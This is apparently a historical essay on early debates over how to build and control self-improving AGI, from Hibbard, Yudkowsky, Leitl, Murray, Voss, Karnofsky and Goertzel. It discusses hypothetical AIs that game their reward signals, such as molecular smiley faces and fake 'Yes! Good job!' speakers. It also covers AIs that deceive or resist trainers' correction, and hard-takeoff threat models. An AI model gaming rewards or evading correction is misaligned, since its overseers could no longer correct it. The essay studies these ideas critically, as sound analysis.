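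Hibbard answered the same day. He agreed that it would be nonsense to say that machines learn intelligence, but he had said that they learn intelligent *behaviours*. He conceded that "cannot" may have been too absolute in his claim that people cannot program such behaviour, though he still thought the claim true in practice. As for the billions of people, he replied that humans reduce strangers to averages only because their brains are small.

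After this correction, Rogers and Hibbard disagreed about little. Both thought that somebody has to build a learner before it can learn anything. They even agreed about goals, since Rogers considered human happiness a much smarter source of rewards than a copy of animal emotions. But Rogers had noticed that Hibbard couldn't say what to build, only what to reward.

Hibbard also used "reinforcement learning" so broadly that the theory is hard to test. In 2006 he counted evolution as an example, because survival reinforces useful mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce theories. Yudkowsky complained that if he named anything else that intelligence needed, Hibbard would say it was already part of reinforcement learning.

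### Smiling faces and molecular speakers

By then the two men had moved on to whether such an AI would be safe. In a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had suggested giving the AI a built-in ability to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy this with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

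Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it required an AI intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI could easily tell them apart but might still class both as things to produce. He cited a well-known story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because this also separated the training pictures.

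He then gave an example in which trainers show an AI three human smiles as good examples, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both classify all fifteen correctly. When the AI has become a superintelligence, it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The first rule picks out only the human smiles, while the second picks out the smiley faces as well. The AI can't tell from the new data which rule the trainers had in mind, and more intelligence would only help it apply the one it had learned.

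Hibbard argued that almost everyone agrees on what a human is, and that an AI would learn to classify things as people do if its training rewarded it for agreeing with them. In a 2004 paper, he had already replaced his design's built-in recognition with two layers of learning. In the first, the AI would learn what happiness is from whether people agreed with its judgements. In the second, it would learn which actions produced happiness. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement, because an AI that sought signs of agreement might build molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

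In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, a simple kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning, he wrote, merely separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky made the same separation himself. But this doesn't answer the example with the smiles, because both rules fit the training data perfectly whichever learning algorithm the AI uses.

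Hibbard's point about consensus has held up better. Language models can tell a smiley face from a person and usually classify much subtler cases as most people would. But an AI can know what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else, if that is what its training rewarded. Trainers could keep correcting it, as Hibbard wanted, and add smiley faces to the bad examples. This would work for mistakes they noticed while the AI could neither deceive nor resist them.

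Hibbard suggested further safeguards, such as having the AI treat a death as the greatest possible unhappiness so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared these to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Hibbard accepted that none of them proved an AI would stay friendly for ever. He thought such a proof was impossible because good learning algorithms depended on things like random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", and that the best anyone could do was make lasting friendliness more likely.

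Hibbard said little about how the machine would improve its own design. If its learning algorithm stayed fixed, the machine would gain skills without becoming better at gaining them, which Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. Hibbard allowed that a superintelligence might modify itself or build its own replacement, but only after it had learned how minds work.

### Leitl and de Garis: evolving a brain

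Leitl thought evolution was the only method known to create intelligence. In evolutionary computing, a program makes many random variations on a solution, tests them all, and uses the best as parents of the next generation. But ordinary software is so fragile that most mutations break it, which leaves almost no working variants to select from.

In May 2000 Leitl proposed to begin by evolving the programs that make mutations. A simulated computer would hold a population of small programs whose only task was to change one another's code. It would delete any that tried to use forbidden memory or ran for too long. The survivors would be programs that could change code without breaking it. Most of the mutations they made would have small effects, so evolution could start on harder problems. Researchers would have to repeat this stage for every new kind of hardware. Leitl admitted that evolution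 had so far produced good circuits only for small tasks.

His fuller design, from October 2000, starts with a network of simple units. Each unit stores some information and can affect the units connected to it. A set of artificial genes determines how the units behave, how they are connected at birth, and how those connections change with experience. Leitl included the starting connections because animals are "anything but randomly wired" at birth. The genes would also control which of them mutate and how often, so that the process of evolution could itself improve. The creature would have one set of inputs for its senses and one set of outputs for movement.

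To run it, he wanted hardware that works like Life, with a huge number of cells that mostly affect their neighbours. He calculated that about 1,000 signal-processing chips would fit into a large computer case and simulate a billion cells, perhaps 100 times a second. Once the creatures were intelligent enough, they would look for the best combination of hardware and software themselves. He thought this second stage needed extreme caution because each improvement might speed up the next.

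De Garis had gone further in practice. De Garis (2001) recalled that he began evolving neural networks in the late 1980s, and claimed that electronic circuits could evolve to a complexity beyond what human engineers can design. In 1997 ATR, the Kyoto research laboratory where he worked, hired an American company to design a brain-building machine. According to Times Higher Education, the machine could evolve a module of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second. The finished brain would have 64,000 modules.

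At that speed the machine could evolve every module in about 18 hours. But a human engineer had to decide what each module should do, which would take about 25 years at ten modules per working day, and a human "brain architect" had to decide how to connect them all. De Garis had left people to design the mind, which was the problem Yudkowsky and Goertzel were working on. Leitl considered him clever but far from certain to succeed, partly because he worked alone on weak hardware and partly because his writings about godlike machines had put off other AI researchers.

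Evolved designs also tend to be hard to understand. In May 2001, Damien Sullivan cited an evolved chip that seemed to depend on a part not connected to the rest of its circuit, and that worked only in a narrow temperature range. The evolved design relied on physical quirks of that chip which an engineer would have avoided. Leitl agreed that such circuits are opaque and that people can't usefully modify them by hand. This is a serious drawback in a seed AI, because an AI that grew out of such a process might understand its own design no better than people understand their brains. According to a version of the LessWrong wiki's page on seed AI, self-improvement might be much harder for evolutionary algorithms and neural networks than for a system built for it.

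### Can an AI improve itself without evolution?

In February 2002, Leitl asked how an AI could plan improvements whose effects lay decades ahead and beyond its power to compute. He argued that it would need evolutionary methods, trying many variations and keeping those that worked. He had already warned Brian Atkins in October 2000 that evolution might get into the institute's project "via the back door" once code was rewriting code. He also thought that an AI operating on its own mind couldn't be trusted to judge the result, so it would need an outside authority, such as its former self or a group of others.

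Yudkowsky had given his answer in 1998. He saw evolution as a fairly clever way of using blind search, and the best method available to anything without intelligence. An intelligent designer can foresee that a change will fail and skip testing it. He agreed that human designs are fragile, comparing them to Lego and evolved designs to tightly packed wood splinters. But he blamed this on people working slowly and attending to only one thing at a time, limits that a superintelligence would not have.

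Evolving a whole AI would also require a large population, and Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to have enough computing power for a thousand seed AIs before someone had enough to build one that improved itself. He would use evolution only for small processes inside the AI, such as forming intuitions.

This answers half of Leitl's objection well. An AI doesn't need random mutations if it can think of promising changes. It still needs some form of selection, because it won't always know which of its ideas are right, and more recent programs for improving code do combine a language model's suggestions with automatic tests. Evolution doesn't avoid the problem of long delays, because if the effects of a change take decades to appear, selection can't act on them any sooner.

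Leitl also expected evolution to continue after the Singularity, whatever the first AI was like. He argued that it begins wherever things make imperfect copies of themselves and compete for limited resources. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would start making varied copies of itself only if it wanted to. When SL4 members discussed the question again in 2004, one accepted that selection would continue but expected minds to design their descendants. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, discusses a more recent form of the argument, Dan Hendrycks's 2023 claim that AI development in a competitive economy meets the usual conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success.

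### How fast, and under whose control

Leitl feared de Garis's route more than the institute's because he thought evolution was the method most likely to work. He expected a slow start, since evolving software that can modify itself would take a great deal of computing. In 2000 he thought self-enhancement would probably spread very quickly after that. By June 2002 he was less sure that the change would be sudden, and he believed people could influence when it started and how fast its early stages went. Yudkowsky told him that "the Singularity wants to be a hard takeoff", because smart minds build smarter minds, and demanded to know how anyone would slow it down. Leitl had no specific scenario. He wanted people to make themselves less vulnerable before anyone built a self-improving AI, but he did not oppose AI as such.

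Loosemore and Hibbard made no comparable forecasts in these debates, so their entries under speed below are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Speed of takeoff | Control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore: find a stable design by experiment | Slow if each new version has to grow up before anyone can judge it, faster if the AI can run many trials at once | No absolute guarantees, though other evidence that an AI is Friendly may be possible |
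| Hibbard: learn from rewards | Gradual while the learning algorithm stays fixed, possibly fast once the AI can redesign it | Depends on what the training rewards; friendliness can become more likely but never certain |
| Leitl and de Garis: evolve a brain | Slow to begin, then possibly explosive, according to Leitl | Leitl thought people could influence the start and the early pace, but could not reliably direct what came later |

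## Why lone designers expected to succeed

Large laboratories had worked on AI for half a century without producing a general intelligence. Yudkowsky still thought that a couple of dozen people could manage it, and others on the lists expected to need even fewer. Nobody set out the reasons in one place, but they add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Intelligence rests on a few insights, so one person can have them all.
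2. The program only has to be a seed, because it will learn or write the rest itself.
3. Existing computers are already fast enough.
4. The experts are on the wrong track, so their failures are no reason to expect a better idea to fail.
5. The program does little at present only because it is still below the threshold at which its own improvements take over.

If all five are true, one person with a good design and a home computer has a real chance of succeeding, but a designer can check only some of them before the system works.

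### What a designer can check early

Peter Voss, who founded the small company Adaptive AI, contributed a chapter to the book Goertzel and Pennachin edited. He predicted that the solution to general intelligence would "seem rather obvious in retrospect" and that the trick was to make a few critical choices correctly. Nobody can confirm this without building the whole system, because an insight that explains one ability may be useless for the next. A designer can still test a particular insight. For example, a learning method that is supposed to be general should learn several unrelated tasks without anyone rewriting it in between.

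The designer can more easily check whether the seed is small, by recording where each new ability comes from. If the program learns most of them by itself, the seed is working. If the designer has to write more code for each one, the project is ordinary software development by very few people, as Goertzel had found with Webmind.

Hardware is harder to judge. Voss's prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, and processed several complex patterns a second while storing hundreds of thousands of features. In 2008 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Above-Average AI Scientists* claimed that a self-improving AI could have become irresistibly powerful on the computers of 1998, and probably on those of 1988. Measurements like Voss's show that one component runs, but not how much computing a complete mind needs, because nobody has the algorithm for one. A designer could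 at least measure how much the program slows down as it learns more, but Voss dealt with scaling only in theory while he worked on small prototypes, though he expected to need very substantial resources to reach human capacity.

To explain why so few experts were following his route, Voss offered figures that he called a caricature. He said that 80% of people in AI don't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or very far off. Of those who remain, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the others have a poor conceptual framework. Taken literally, these figures leave 16 people in every 10,000.

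Few researchers were trying to build a general intelligence, as anyone can check from their publications. But Yudkowsky gave a less flattering explanation for this in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He argued that able people such as John McCarthy had attempted general AI in the early days because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as able as Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, knew his limits and worked on something else, so the field attracted people who didn't see the difficulty. Either explanation would leave the field nearly empty, so its emptiness is not evidence that anyone's design would work.

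The existence of a threshold is the hardest premise to test, because a seed that will take off next year looks much the same today as a program that will never do anything. The idea isn't foolish, but a designer can test it only by saying beforehand where the threshold is and agreeing to give up the design if the program reaches it and nothing happens.

People who believe in a threshold can even see a failed attempt as a narrow escape. In 2007 a commenter on Dale's blog post *The Superlative Summary* recalled an SL4 message from about 2004 in which Michael Wilson reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI. The commenter was quoting from memory, so Wilson's wording may have been different. The commenter thought there was zero chance of an enthusiast accidentally producing a world-destroying AI over the holidays, and was struck that nobody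 on the list had found the remark outrageous.

### "One mad genius"

By September 2005 Wilson had a considered view of how many people the job required, which he gave on a smaller list for would-be designers of seed AI. Justin Corwin (2005) shared the argument on SL4 in *Fwd*.

Wilson thought that the first AGI might well come from "one mad genius", though this designer would still have to build on earlier work and study past failures closely. He doubted that a large team would help. Programmers usually divide a big system into parts, so that each person needs to know only how the other parts connect to theirs. Wilson thought an AGI was too hard to explain and too tightly interconnected for this. He had tried to design one with other people, and found that this worked only for trivial designs. He allowed that the architect might have assistants who followed instructions and designed the supporting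 systems.

Corwin, whose signature linked to Adaptive AI's website, replied that he knew of no evidence for this theory. He couldn't think of anyone who had supplied both the new idea and the complete final design for a complicated part of the modern world.

His example was Google. Although it seems to be the simple idea of two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, other people designed the cluster of cheap computers it runs on, the file system that holds its data, and MapReduce, which splits a job among many machines. Page and Brin may have seen the need for these systems and even specified them, but the systems shaped the company in ways the founders hadn't planned, and for a long time allowed it to maintain the largest database of web pages.

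Corwin also doubted that anyone solves every problem they are able to solve. People get stuck, prefer the more interesting parts, or run out of ideas, and a person working alone has nobody to point out a conceptual mistake. He concluded that AI would need a culture to support it, though he left open whether one company could provide that culture.

Google is good evidence that a large finished system needs many designers, but weaker evidence against Wilson, who was talking about the first AGI. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux by himself, and thousands of programmers later turned it into something businesses could rely on. Wilson could hope that a seed AI would do those later programmers' work itself. His case then depends on how much one person has to finish before the AI can take over. If Wilson was right that an AGI doesn't divide into separate parts, it may be impossible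 to start with a small piece of one.

*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes Yudkowsky's later argument that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra people. This supports Wilson's doubts about large teams, but it gives little support to the case for a lone designer in a hurry, who lacks both.

### Murray and Mind.Forth

Arthur T. Murray came closest of anyone on the lists to Wilson's picture of a single architect. He used the name Mentifex, made-up Latin for "mindmaker". According to The Seattle Times' *Arthur Theodore Murray Obituary*, which his family wrote, he was fluent in fourteen languages, had studied classics, and had taught German and Latin. He began programming his AI in 1993 on an Amiga home computer. In 1998 he moved it to Forth, a language popular with robot builders, and called it Mind.Forth.

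Murray's theory came from linguistics. He thought a mind consists of concepts that activate one another. This would be enough for a dog, which can fetch a stick and invite someone to throw it again. People also have grammar, which guides the activity from concept to concept until it forms a sentence, and he believed this was why human thought is so much more powerful. In Mentifex AI's *AI Mind FAQ*, he wrote that many projects failed because their programmers had no well-developed theory of mind and so didn't know what to build. He considered his own design an educated guess, and thought evolving a mind could take millions of years.

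Murray's *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots* explains how the program works. Suppose someone types "bears eat honey", "fish eat bugs" and "cats eat fish", and then asks "what do cats eat".

1. The program stores the letters of each word in one part of its memory and gives the word a numbered concept in another. Tags connect the concepts that occurred together.
2. The question activates the concepts for cats and eating. The program's grammar calls for a subject, and it picks the most active noun, "cats".
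3. Activation spreads from "cats" to the verbs connected with it, and the program picks "eat".
4. Activation from the subject and the verb combines to select the object, which Murray called the "slosh-over" effect. If each connection adds one point, "honey" and "bugs" get one point from "eat", while "fish" gets one from "eat" and another from "cats".
5. The program looks up the spelling of the three words and prints "CATS EAT FISH". The concepts it has used gradually become less active, but for a while they can still influence the next sentence.

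Until late 2001, the program activated all three words at once. Murray then decided that the choice of each concept should depend partly on the one before it, so that the thought would form as the program produced it. He also added a display of how active each concept was when the program chose it, so that anyone could see why it had produced "fish".

The program accepted only simple statements, their negations and questions about them. It worked best when users typed plural nouns and introduced one new word at a time. If users left it alone, it soon began to repeat itself. A misspelled word could stay in its memory until someone typed the word correctly. When the user switched it off, it lost everything it had learned and kept only a vocabulary that Murray had built in.

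Outside the lists, Paul Frenger, who had himself written about robots and neural networks in Forth, was sympathetic to Murray's program. He described it in December 1998 in *SIGPLAN Notices*, a journal about programming languages. Six years later, in *Forth and AI revisited*, Frenger (2004) found its ability to understand three-part sentences interesting and credited it with learning new things and connecting recent experiences with older ones. He warned that newcomers might find the code hard to grasp, but thought a dedicated student would learn much from it. His praise is fair for an unusual Forth program, but it doesn't support Murray's larger claims.

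Murray made the boldest of these in September 2003, in the Usenet discussion *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*: "AI has been solved in theory and in primitive, free AI source code." By his own later account, the program was then still producing false associations. He dated the breakthrough behind the fix to June 2006 and declared the program a true AI in January 2008. He had not withdrawn his 2003 claim during years in which the program often produced gibberish, and it is hard to see what result would have made him do so.

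David B. Held, who had complained that Murray's announcement had nothing to do with C++, replied with a lot of abuse and some good objections. He wrote that Murray's diagrams skipped over brain circuits that researchers spend their careers studying, and that Murray left these for volunteers to program. Held would take the theory seriously if it predicted something new about intelligence that experiments or observations of brain-damaged patients later confirmed, or if Murray produced a program at least as intelligent as those of existing projects. He suggested comparing the theory with ACT-R, a set of models from Carnegie Mellon University that each explain how people solve a particular problem.

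Murray replied politely and conceded more than his announcement suggested. He agreed that the program was "precariously brittle" and defended its numbered concepts as a way to "start somewhere". He said that freelance programmers could scale it up once enough of them had joined, and that reasoning was the next step if he could find funding. He did not offer a prediction or a comparison with another program, so he met neither of Held's conditions.

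One of Held's arguments was that anything remotely intelligent would need detailed copies of the brain's many specialised problem solvers, but language models have done without them. Murray was right to expect a great deal from language, though he wrote his grammar by hand and language models learned theirs from text.

Murray called Mind.Forth a seed AI only in the sense that other people could grow new programs from it. At least one person did, adding e-mail and web access. The program couldn't examine or change its own code, so it showed weak self-improvement at most. Murray acknowledged that people would have to do the programming until AIs learned how.

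He promoted the project in so many places that some readers of SL4 and other forums came to see him as a pest. His family wrote that to the end of his life he wanted the work to be widely understood and useful to others. He died in February 2024, aged 77.

### Voss and Adaptive AI

Voss also believed he had found a direct path, but he had money and a staff. After selling a software company he had listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, he spent ten years studying intelligence, according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*. He founded Adaptive AI in 2001. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked there for a time and helped write the part of Voss's chapter that compares the project with other research.

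Unlike Murray, who started with language, Voss wanted to leave language, logic and abstract thought until later. He believed the difficult part was forming concepts from experience, as a young child or a higher animal can, and that human thinking needed no further basic mechanisms. His system would first use a few hand-written skills to acquire a large amount of knowledge. Once it understood its own design well enough, it would begin to improve the design as well.

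When the chapter was written, the company had built a prototype for the first stage. It took in data through virtual senses and stored everything it learned in a single network, which grew denser where the data required more detail. The prototype matched new patterns to stored ones even when they differed slightly. A separate part adjusted settings such as learning speed and noise tolerance. Most of the methods were already known, and Voss considered the main innovation to be how he chose and combined them.

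He planned to test it on three tasks in simulated worlds. In one, it would guard a building by monitoring video screens and alarm panels. It would learn what was normal just by watching, learn about minor disturbances from examples, and treat anything else as an emergency. It would also have to learn to look more closely when something seemed wrong. The other two tasks were to name at least a hundred objects on request and to find its way through a maze of moving obstacles.

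Voss accepted that other programs had done all this before, but his would have to do it without task-specific programming. This is a sensible test of generality, because if a programmer has to step in, the system can't learn the task alone. However, he gave no scores, and he described the work as barely approaching the abilities of higher animals.

The company finished its first engine in 2008, and Voss launched a business to sell the technology. In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, he said that selling it had helped validate the approach but shifted the company's attention entirely to customers' specific needs. He added, "Our AGI research was essentially halted." His chapter had already warned that commercial considerations sometimes hijack a project. In 2014 he started another company to resume the research.

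His later system, Aigo, became a commercial chatbot. The Atlas Society's promotional profile *Peter Voss* claims that Aigo has replaced thousands of call-centre agents and calls it a "proto-AGI", with human-level intelligence still to come. Customers' willingness to pay suggests that the technology was useful but doesn't show that it was general, because a system that does nothing else can still answer a company's telephone calls. Voss's central claim, that no further basic mechanisms were needed, remained untested when the research stopped.

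### How peers told designs apart

Nobody on the lists agreed a common standard for judging a design, but critics kept asking for the same four things. Murray and Voss compare as follows:

| What critics asked for | Murray | Voss |
|---|---|---|
| A running demonstration | Anyone could download Mind.Forth and question it | A working prototype, and later a commercial product |
| A stated failure condition | None | A test task fails if a programmer has to step in, but no result would rule out the whole approach |
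| An account of why earlier attempts failed | They had no theory of mind | They relied on hand-coded knowledge or worked on narrow problems, with criticisms of named projects |
| Contact with existing results | General appeals to linguistics, which Held found too vague to check | Published methods for learning and matching patterns |

A demonstration shows little unless the program does something that a much simpler one couldn't. Held illustrated this with a one-line program that printed "Hello, world!", which he jokingly praised for its cheerful personality and its awareness of other people. A failure condition is more useful because it stops the designer from explaining away every disappointment. Yudkowsky's five-level theory did well on the tests of existing results and earlier failures, but he had no program to demonstrate. The four tests are better at exposing a weak design than at identifying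 one that will work. Voss did reasonably well on all of them but had not built a general intelligence.

Designers did not have to pass any such test before starting a project. Yudkowsky realised this at an early AGI conference, when he had lunch with the head of a funded project at a major corporation and learned that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky thought nobody could understand minds well enough to build one while rejecting the best explanation of where minds came from. Commenters on his essay disagreed, and one listed philosophers and mathematicians with unusual religious or political beliefs who had done important work on rationality.

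Another commenter didn't trust Yudkowsky to judge people who thought very differently from him. Yudkowsky replied that he was making only broad distinctions. He also accepted Robin Hanson's point that if the famous researchers seemed the most intelligent to him, he might just be judging people by the same signs that had made them famous.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended people who tried to build AGI anyway. At twelve he had tried to write a program that could pass the Turing test. He finished the user interface and the code that split sentences into words, but got stuck on the code that was supposed to understand them. He thought the attempt had been worth a day's work, and that AGI researchers who failed at their main goal might still succeed at something else. Yudkowsky replied that one can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock.

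He was just as critical of his younger self. He had compared himself with other people who announced they would build an AGI and had become "way too impressed" with himself, when he should have compared himself with someone like Norvig. By 2008 he no longer thought most of these designers were dangerous individually, but he worried that as a group they could learn from one another's partial successes and might eventually assemble an AI that none of them understood.

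## How outsiders reviewed the claims, and how the forecasts turned out

Most of the early critics were designers themselves or belonged to the same mailing lists. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, assessed charities as co-executive director of GiveWell. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and he read a large share of its publications. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

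### Tools and agents

Karnofsky complained that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so a general AI that worked as a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than one that acted on its own.

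Some people had told him that AGI would almost certainly come from an AI rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims:

- The idea of a self-improving algorithm sounds powerful, but it had not led to many "explosions" in software, although narrow programs could use it too.
- A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement, or continue until it reached a set level of intelligence. The process would then stop and yield a better tool.
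- The relevant ability to self-improve would probably arrive with strong general AI or after it. Any software that had this ability could therefore already serve as a powerful tool, and people could use it to work on safety.

The lack of intelligence explosions is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he also expected nothing dramatic below a certain threshold. The proposal to stop after a set number of rounds doesn't limit how much the AI gains in each round. Stopping at a set level would require a reliable measure of intelligence, which nobody had. Karnofsky's last point has held up best, since language models were useful to millions of people well before they could do much AI research.

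Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn, how to think and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it failed to explain why ordinary software works without such goals.

Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, both published replies in 2012. They argued that tools had dangers of their own, and that studying tools and other alternatives was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. They treated a self-improving agent as only one approach, a much looser commitment than the institute's original plan to build a seed AI.

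Companies have since connected language models to other software and let them carry out tasks, so a system that can work as a tool doesn't necessarily stay one. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was therefore to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

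He also doubted that the theory would work for those who did use it. He imagined that the institute had an apparently airtight argument for its AI's safety, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. Muehlhauser replied that this objection depended on the one about tools. If agents are so dangerous, it matters a great deal whether a safer alternative exists.

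Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. The figure partly supports the institute, since it implies that a superhuman agent would be about as dangerous as Yudkowsky feared. The two men disagreed about whether theory could do much to reduce the danger.

Karnofsky was also sceptical of a sudden jump to general AI. He expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another, and thought they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

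### Could the institute do the job?

The institute hoped to develop AI and a theory of Friendliness before anyone else developed AI, but Karnofsky saw no qualifications or achievements that suited it to this task. It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing a harmless invention that outsiders could recognise as impressive. Its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

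Karnofsky had also asked for impressive endorsements. In a conversation the year before (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, said he knew little about its research output and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". These remarks endorsed the institute's warning but gave donors no reason to think it could build an AI.

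Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's review before publication and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. His later reply listed achievements that included the institute's conferences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and his Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. These succeeded in recruiting and persuading people, but none involved getting a program to improve itself.

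Karnofsky added that he liked the new leadership and expected some improvement.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, though the only project he directed there was OpenCog, which the institute helped to fund at its start in 2008. By 2010, commenters on his blog were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered that October with a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished.

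The post attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. He denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He had found no clear argument for it in the institute's writings, so he put one together from what its supporters said:

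| Premise | Goertzel's view in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about people | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
| Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI is obviously as capable as a highly intelligent person, and the path to that level would be somewhat gradual |
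| A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly AI will very probably end badly for people | Unknown until researchers have experimented with early AGIs |

He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. Like Loosemore, he thought that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as "artificial toddlers", study their behaviour and then decide whether to continue. This plan is sensible only if such systems can't take off while people study them, so it depends on his answer to the third premise.

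In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel recounted a 2010 exchange as an example of a pattern he had met repeatedly. The institute's Anna Salamon told his class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. By his account, she then retreated to the weaker claim that there was some risk and that people should be careful.

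Goertzel asked the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting this when he said publicly that the idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. His admission, twelve years after the institute's founding, was the most damaging in either exchange. He planned to write out the arguments and defend whatever he still believed afterwards.

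Goertzel was right that the odds for a random mind are weak evidence about a mind that people design and teach. But even a designed AI can fail to do what its designers intended, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of the smiling faces.

Goertzel also relied on intuition. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine with the goal of reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse would ever give that goal up. Goertzel thought such a goal was "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos. He thought an AI free to revise its goals in light of experience was very unlikely to end up with it, but acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for this. He estimated that OpenCog, the project he was defending, was "maybe 50% implemented".

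By 2015 the institute's ideas had reached a much larger public through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, an article that takes its title from the book, summed up what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believed in six points. He tended to agree with the first four:

- Superintelligence is very likely possible.
- Machines that improve themselves are a very likely way to reach it.
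- People will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine will become.
- A human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably stop pursuing them eventually.

He agreed only partly that an AI's new goals would probably have little in common with human values, and mostly rejected the conclusion that this would quite likely end the human race. He argued that people would shape the first AGIs by teaching them, and that those AGIs would in turn shape their successors. This is in some tension with his acceptance that the original goals would probably not last, because teaching is much less reassuring if an AI is likely to abandon what it was taught.

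Goertzel also recalled that in the institute's early years he often heard people say Yudkowsky might be the only person alive intelligent enough to solve the problem of Friendly AI. The feeling then was that Yudkowsky might announce a breakthrough any day. By 2015 nobody around the institute seemed to expect a finished design from him alone. The institute had hired young mathematicians, and Goertzel found their theorems interesting but saw no practical implications so far.

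### Wang: safety depends on the design

Pei Wang, Goertzel's former colleague, had become an AGI researcher at Temple University. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012), Muehlhauser began with the points he and Goertzel had agreed on, such as that AGI would need careful effort to turn out well. Wang accepted them, but said his agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser then asked whether researchers should speed up AI safety work and slow down AI capabilities work.

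Wang thought people were very unlikely to learn how to make AGI safe before they had the right idea of what it was and how to build it. He expected the main method to be education, meaning control over what an AI experiences, though he said even this could not guarantee safety. He saw serious conceptual problems in Yudkowsky's approach, and said most AGI researchers did not accept it and had not bothered to criticise it.

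His position fits his definition of intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system that keeps adapting depends on its experience as well as its original program, so its designers cannot settle its behaviour in advance. But this is also a reason for caution, because if safety research has to wait until researchers know how to build AGI, they may have very little time for it between finding a working design and running it.

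### The dated forecasts

Yudkowsky changed his forecast dates several times. In *Staring into the Singularity*, a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes at length, he supposed that each doubling of computing speed takes two years of work. Once AIs do the work, they finish the first doubling in two years, the next in one and the next in six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. This assumes that doublings never get harder. Using figures for the computers of the time and the human brain, he arrived at 2021.

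In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a seed AI. By 17 January 2001 he expected the Singularity in 2008, with a range extending to 2020, and considered 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point". He explained the change mainly by saying he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that the brain needs so many neurons largely because each one is slow, so a fast chip could do the same work with far fewer parts.

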